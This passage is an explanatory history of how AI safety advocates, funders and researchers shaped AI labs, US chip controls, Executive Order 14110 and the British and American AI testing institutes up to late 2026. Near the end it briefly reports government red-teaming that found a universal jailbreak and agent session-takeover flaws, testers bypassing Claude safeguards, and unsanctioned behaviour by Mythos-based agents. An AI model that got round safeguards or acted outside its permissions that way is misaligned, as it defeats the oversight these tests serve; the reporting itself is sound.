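| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 |
| April 2021 | Huawei | PanGu-α | 200 |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 |

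The largest published model grew about elevenfold between February 2019 and February 2020. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around February 2021, so GPT-3 was roughly nine months early. This estimate is crude, because a model's ability depends on more than its size. It also understates how much safety researchers sped up AI, since the companies that scaled up in 2019 had already seen GPT-2.

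The critics answer that publishing research is different from racing. Hao reports that Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computers for one giant model after GPT-3, and that its leaders declined until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who asked for more resources. But Google did train PaLM before ChatGPT, and it had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 without letting the public use it. So others were already building large models, and OpenAI was unusual mainly in releasing one to the public, which it did after Amodei's group had left. The critics' guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years therefore looks too high, and it includes the effects of Altman's and Microsoft's decisions as well as Amodei's.

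### What RLHF cost, by its inventor's estimate

Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

Christiano's critics thought the effect was much larger. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT brought in $10 billion of extra AI investment, out of a total that he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that AI progress would have been one to four weeks slower without ChatGPT's release. The commenter thought the extra money did three to five times as much harm as average AI investment because more of it went towards AGI, and he raised his estimate by half after reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users.

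Both were guessing, and Christiano was judging his own work. He also had a good argument that the public would soon have discovered how capable models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On this view, ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by three and a half months at most. But GPT-4 used RLHF too, so the argument clears RLHF of blame only if somebody else would have developed it by then.

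In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. He said Schulman already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. A commenter objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would help companies sell AI.

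The work of rival labs doesn't settle whether safety researchers sped up AI. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had run the RLHF team at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic also had the method, because some of its founders had worked on it at OpenAI. The labs that had RLHF by late 2022 had mostly got it from the same small circle of safety researchers, which suggests that it would have come later without them, though perhaps not by much.

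Another commenter pointed out that, by this defence, Christiano's group deserves little credit for the benefit as well as little blame for the harm, since others would soon have done the same work. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. The defence works only if the head start helped alignment research proportionately more than it helped the industry. This is plausible for RLHF, because very few people were working on alignment in 2017, but much less plausible for GPT-3.

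The remaining defence is that moving faster can be safer. Christiano and others at OpenAI worried that if companies scaled up slowly while chips kept getting cheaper, somebody would later make a sudden, dangerous jump. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones. Critics reply that early spending on chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, rather than just using up a fixed stock. They add that anyone in a race can use the same excuse. Both objections seem right, although better models have made possible some safety experiments that nobody could have run in 2017.

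### Has Anthropic changed its rivals?

Defenders of Anthropic say that a careful company at the frontier can set norms for the others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later reporters obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic proposed a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. The statement and the presentation don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can keep its methods secret and still race. But competitors respond to products too, and in October 2024 Anthropic was the first big developer to release a model that operated a computer by itself.

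By 2026 OpenAI had shifted its attention to software developers and business customers after Anthropic's success with them, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That is clear evidence of a rival following Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic's main attempt to set a safety norm was its 2023 promise to pause if its precautions fell behind. Other companies made similar promises before Anthropic loosened its own.

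Anthropic's restraint was easier to see in 2026. It finished a model called Mythos in February but kept it from general release until June because of its hacking abilities, while giving selected organisations early access for cybersecurity work. Unlike in 2022, some outsiders could use the delay to protect themselves. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Only Anthropic can verify this estimate, which is also the newsletter's complaint about the company's later delays.

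### Anthropic at the end of 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That year Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and in appeal to business customers. A partial measure from the payments company Ramp put its share of businesses' spending on AI usage at 60.5 per cent in one week of October. On 19 November it became the first frontier AI developer to list on a stock exchange. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

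Anthropic's seven founders kept control of the company. They jointly hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder questions, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the board. A group of safety advocates therefore runs one of the leading laboratories and can decide what it builds and when it releases it. This is the largest source of influence that advocates have gained since 2015.

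They have voting power, but competition limits how freely they can use it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

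Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 87 per cent of a year's revenue at October's rate. Many of the contracts can't be cancelled, so Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computers if its founders voted to slow down.

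## 2017–2023: Donors, think tanks and fellowships in Washington

In Washington, Open Philanthropy paid to start a research centre at Georgetown University, helped set up a fellowship for technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and supported work at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. People with ties to these grants worked on both policies, although many others also wanted them.

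### The money

The whole field of AI safety spent about $9 million in 2017, and effective altruists gave it roughly $40 million in 2019. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, estimated that the funder's yearly AI grants grew by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. The totals varied so much that the trend was weak, but extending it gave $105 million for 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected about $70 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $351 million that year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

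The second regular source of funding is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, has financed since 2019. The table compares its AI safety grants with two counts of Open Philanthropy's, one that outsiders compiled from published grants and one from Open Philanthropy itself.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, outside count | Open Philanthropy, own count | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
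|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | not published | $30 million |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $168 million | $13.2 million |
| 2025 | about $400 million | $351 million | $35 million |
| 2026 (expected) | no separate count | over $1 billion | $20–40 million |

The outside figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The 2025 figure comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which includes a wider set of grants, so the sixfold jump between the two sources is mostly due to the change in method. Coefficient Giving's own figures, which include security work and efforts to bring people into the field, roughly doubled.

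For a few months in 2022, the field had a third big donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. It opened in February and had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. At that rate, it would have given them more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in all of 2023. When FTX collapsed that November, many people who had received grants after 11 August had to return the money. After that, most of the field depended on Tallinn and on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy.

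New donors have since made the field less dependent on its earlier donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million, though its programme also covers biosecurity and young people. The bulletin's estimates add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $550 million for 2025, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly because it expects another wave of donors.

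Most of this money pays for research, and donors spent far less on influence in Washington. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to the end of 2024 came to about $336 million, less than Anthropic raised in one funding round in April 2022.

### How grants became staff

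In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the office that funds research for the American intelligence agencies and earlier worked at Oxford on risks to humanity's survival. CSET mostly published on subjects that officials already cared about, such as chips, skilled workers and China's military. By 2021 it had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly all of its income, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

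The Biden administration then hired staff from CSET. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology.

Buchanan joined the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying him, and the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where he became an obvious person to recruit, but the government's reimbursements meant it was not paying his White House salary.

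Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on emerging technology, including fellowships. He was also one of five trustees of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board, but stepped down in December 2023 to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work.

The third route was the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, its head, Remco Zwetsloot, had also worked at CSET, and Open Philanthropy gave the institute its first $2.9 million. Horizon selects and trains people who know about AI or biotechnology, helps them find an office that will take them, and pays them while they work there, usually for a year or two.

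In October 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had one. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

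Fellowships of this kind have a long history in Washington. TechCongress, an unrelated programme, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices since it began, and its founder modelled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. Victoria Houed, a former TechCongress fellow, said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that rank, committee seats and length of service matter more in Congress than good ideas. Schmidt Futures, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid for staff in the White House science office, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022).

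The policies proposed by the offices with fellows suggest that Houed was right. In their May 2024 roadmap for AI policy, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young recommended at least $32 billion a year of research spending outside defence and left binding safety rules to the committees. Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, went further. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence. But Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, in a hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so Blumenthal could have got the idea without his fellow. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

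### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a speed of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for moving data between chips. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training large models, reached both limits. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and moved data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make those chips.

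Lawyers and engineers at the Commerce Department wrote the rule, and the National Security Council staff pushed it through the government. CSET's influence is clearest in the research that preceded the rule. From 2019, Saif Khan and his colleagues there mapped which countries make each part of a chip factory and argued that America and its allies could deny China the equipment. Khan joined the National Security Council staff too. Semafor, a news site, later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the policy.

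The government was already moving in this direction, though. The Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to stop its company ASML from selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines, cut the telecoms company Huawei off from foreign chips made with American technology, and restricted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In March 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule by citing China's weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own people, and did not mention the risk of losing control of AI.

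Some new restriction on China was likely even without CSET. Its former staff probably had more influence on the design of the restrictions, which covered a whole country and set limits by computing power, whereas earlier measures had mostly named individual companies. This is a judgement based on their expertise, because the government has not published the drafts. Advocates had more success here than almost anywhere else in these years, but national security officials also wanted the restrictions for their own reasons.

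The controls' effect on AI risk is harder to judge. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the A100's speed but moved data at 400 gigabytes a second, and the government took a year to close the loophole. Smugglers supplied some of the restricted chips. Supporters think the controls slowed Chinese companies and gave America room to be careful. Critics say they gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and made an agreement between the two countries on AI less likely. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has a good way to weigh one against the other.

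The Trump administration withdrew a Biden rule from January 2025 that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. It did not rescind the 2022 export controls, as the Washington Examiner's report suggests, but it did loosen them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about three times as fast as the 2022 controls allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

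### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4 dealt most directly with catastrophic risk. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found.

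Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, so the government would learn about the machines that could produce such a model as well as the model itself. The order defined the models it covered partly by their ability to help people make biological weapons or to escape human control through deception. Safety advocates had been warning about that kind of deception for years.

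The order did not require companies to get a licence or limit what they could release. A company could report alarming test results and sell the model the next day. By outside estimates, nobody had released a model above the reporting threshold by January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. During the order's fifteen months, the reporting requirement therefore applied mainly to plans to train models and to large computing clusters.

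RAND's part in the drafting became public through Politico and then through a hostile 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before the signing, that RAND had helped with the order. He also cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section, and pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September.

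RAND's spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. This is compatible with Politico's account, because a first draft can be both long and preliminary. Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than Cruz claimed, because the White House had been working on the order for months by September and Alstott may have been describing ideas already in the draft. A dated draft would settle the question, but none is public.

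Several others besides RAND also shaped the order. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, ran the work, with Buchanan as the White House's special adviser on AI. In July 2023 seven companies had promised Biden that they would test their models and share information about risks, and the order partly turned that promise into a duty. Barack Obama met industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination, an aide told Good Morning America for *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. With ChatGPT less than a year old, Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI without RAND. It is much less certain that the order would have contained a threshold in operations or the clause about escaping human control. On the four steps, this is a changed decision, at least in its wording, with no known change in the outcome.

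### Politico's investigation and the replies

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published his investigation of the fellowships on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before the signing. He described a network, linked by money and staff to OpenAI and Anthropic, that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics told him that these links were a conflict of interest and that the network's push would distract Congress from regulating harms AI was already causing. According to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements.

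Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows. He also explained that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before Horizon was a separate legal entity. Zwetsloot told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that Horizon "builds pipelines into public service for people working on emerging tech". That description of recruitment helps answer a charge of lobbying, but a funder can still have influence by choosing which kind of expert to train, without giving anyone instructions.

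Lazzaro exaggerated when he called the influence covert. By the following summer, at least, Cruz's staff could cite a page on Horizon's own website that introduced the fellows. Cruz made a worse mistake when he described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, since its money comes mainly from Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook.

Moskovitz, however, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and by 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. He moved it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Anthropic also lobbied the Trump administration to keep chip controls. But CSET was arguing for them in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic had no product to protect when the Commerce Department imposed them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered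 only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

The complaint that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms is hard to confirm from what the government did. Biden's order had sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Williams (2023), writing for a privacy group in *Summary*, welcomed its attention to high-risk AI and its instruction that agencies examine the personal information they buy from data brokers. In Congress, a broad privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, more than a year before Politico counted the fellows. It then stalled, largely because Californians feared that it would override their state's law. Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and they had more obvious reasons than Open Philanthropy to oppose rules that would bind them immediately.

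Crowding out may still have happened in ways that votes don't reflect, because senators have limited time and the fellows helped decide what they read. The company executives whom the Senate invited to its AI sessions that autumn may have had the same effect, and critics objected to them as well.

Some advocates dislike the approach for a different reason. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns because they might lose their influence with AI companies. Tallinn's fund is a partial exception, since his priorities include speed limits on AI development and off-switches. If Elmore is right, these institutions kept their access by giving up a popular movement that might have given the fellows' advice more weight in Congress. Her claim is hard to check because grants that nobody made seldom leave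 a public record.

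## 2023–2026: Safety researchers in the British and American AI institutes

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work underlies modern AI. The statement recommended no policy, which made it easy to sign. Within six months Britain and the United States had each announced a government institute to test frontier models, and both later hired people who shared the signatories' fears.

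### From the statement to Bletchley

The three chief executives had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. In ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian account of the meeting, Sunak asks them why they signed the statement and invites them to a summit on AI safety. Because the statement had not yet been published, either Sunak had seen it in advance or the account merges several conversations. The executives agreed to give the government early access to their newest models so that its experts could test them. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and the promise of access on 12 June.

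In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, which it said would help Britain build and adopt safe AI. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made Ian Hogarth its chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce became a laboratory for testing AI models. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and the Center for AI Safety was one of its first partners.

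Advocates can therefore fairly claim to have changed the taskforce's purpose, since the April announcement describes the earlier plan, but they did not create the taskforce. Sunak also had his own reasons, as Britain could not match American spending on models but could hope to lead in testing them.

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. As the summit ended, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute with Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" chance of humanity losing control of AI.

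Speaking in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute. The summit had less to do with its creation than the timing suggests, because two days earlier President Biden had signed an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI.

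### The people they hired

The British institute recruited from the companies it would be testing. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, once head of OpenAI's RLHF team, came from Google DeepMind to direct the institute's research. In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, also made Leung his AI adviser, giving her regular access to a head of government, which few safety advocates have had. She split her week between Downing Street and the institute and reported directly to him, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

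Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes her new, lighter role. Irving now runs the research organisation Resolution. Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, now direct the institute.

The American institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. Its best-known recruit was Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024. After leaving OpenAI he had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release. He gave up his position as an Anthropic trustee to take the government job. In 2023 he had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported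 that some NIST staff threatened to resign over his appointment because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, under a president hostile to the movement.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Name | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI since autumn 2026 |
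| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Head in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Arvind Raman, acting |
| Budget in mid-2026 | About $85 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Staff in July 2026 | More than three times the American number | Less than a third of the British number |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
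| Power to block a release | None | None |

### Two budgets and two ratios

Two published comparisons of the budgets seem to conflict. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's.

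The difference comes from a loan. Transformer's total of $15 million for 2026 combines the $10 million that Congress provides with half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. A British budget of about $85 million is 8.5 times the money from Congress and 5.7 times the total with the loan, so both ratios can be right. The Associated Press figure, which excludes the loan, is the better guide to what the centre can rely on, since the loan will run out.

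Congress has given the centre the same $10 million for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, but his bill would provide $20 million, the ceiling set by the House's spending committee. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that people who can test AI models earn far more in industry.

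The gap is about to widen, because the British government promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If it spends the money over three years, that adds £40 million a year.

### The American centre under Trump

Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and later joined Anthropic. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said the name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Trump had revoked Biden's order and could easily have closed the institute, but it kept testing models and published assessments of Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's, which suited an administration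 worried about China.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. He had studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The AI safety movement had spent years training people for posts like this one, and he had the background its advocates would want. The White House removed him after four days. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the Washington Post found that officials acted after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Some of the experience that qualified him for the job thus seems to have led to his removal. The public evidence for this motive is second-hand, but nobody has offered another explanation.

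His successor, Chris Fall, had a doctorate in neuroscience, a long career in government science, and no known link to AI safety groups. He resigned after three months, without a public explanation, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director.

Fall's CAISI had little influence on the largest decisions about frontier models. In June the Commerce Department temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the findings had little effect because the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to Trump. NDTV noted that the White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting software weaknesses.

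In the same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Congress asked for an explanation in August, but the centre had not resumed publication by November. Outsiders can no longer check what the government has learned about a model, or whether anybody acted on it.

By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November the Associated Press wrote that officials had been asked to report informally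 to a White House office.

The Associated Press relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and The Information on a serving White House official. The change they describe is fairly credible because the sources come from different camps and agree on it. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while critics told the Associated Press that political staff could now alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Supporters think that moving closer to Trump might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, since answering to the president's aides gives testers more access to decisions but less freedom to contradict the aides in public.

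### British access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute kept its funding and its freedom to publish, but it depends on foreign companies for access to their models. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department. No statute gives it the right to see a model or requires a company to fix the problems its testers find.

The promises of 2023 were slow to take effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, several of them before release, according to ПульсХаб. That February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images as the institute's new focus and drops bias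 and free speech. Kyle promised that the work would not change, and the institute kept studying loss of control. It opened a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without submitting it to the British institute, although American organisations had tested it. Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute had missed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on an earlier Mythos model. A company could withhold its next model because it disliked such publicity, but there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason.

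Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had judged them secure. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would get the models before release after all. He had lobbied Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for making the talks possible. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

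### What companies changed after the tests

The best evidence that government tests have changed a product came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining the filters that block dangerous answers. The American centre found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI repaired them within one business day.

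Anthropic reported a larger change. It said that government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question, and that it rebuilt part of its safeguards to block the whole class of attack.

Transformer found a similar pattern in 2026. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The difference may reflect the British institute's skill and funding, but American testers may also have reported their findings privately, so the count is weak evidence of how good they are.

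All of this evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from looking responsive. But they described specific flaws in their own products, which firms rarely do for publicity, and a fix is easier to verify than a claim of good intentions. Commercial testers might have found some of the same flaws, but they would have had more trouble testing for biological weapons risks, where government staff can use classified knowledge.

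The British institute has changed companies' decisions about safeguards, but there is no public case of a company cancelling or delaying a release because of its findings. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. Anthropic released the model anyway. The company may have had other defences outside the model, but nothing published suggests that the tests affected the release date.

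### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, which Bengio chaired and for which the British institute ran the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Ninety-six experts, including nominees of 30 countries, worked on the full report. A second edition followed in February 2026. The review's closest model is the United Nations climate panel, whose scientists summarise the evidence for governments. Bengio's experts did not recommend policies, and they recorded their disagreements, for instance about how soon people might lose control of AI.

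The first full International AI Safety Report was meant to inform the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, less than two weeks after the report was published. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing declaration, which covered catastrophic risks in far less detail than the Bletchley declaration had. The report gave ministers from rival countries an agreed summary of the evidence, but they gave it little attention.

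The International AI Safety Report may have mattered more to the people who draft rules. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, also chaired one of the groups that wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the same evidence reached that code through him. But he would have brought his own knowledge to that job without the report, and no government has attributed a decision to it. Its clearest achievement is that officials who want to act on AI risks can cite a document that Chinese and American experts worked on together, instead of relying on an advocacy group.

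### The letter of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the new prime minister that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. They said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

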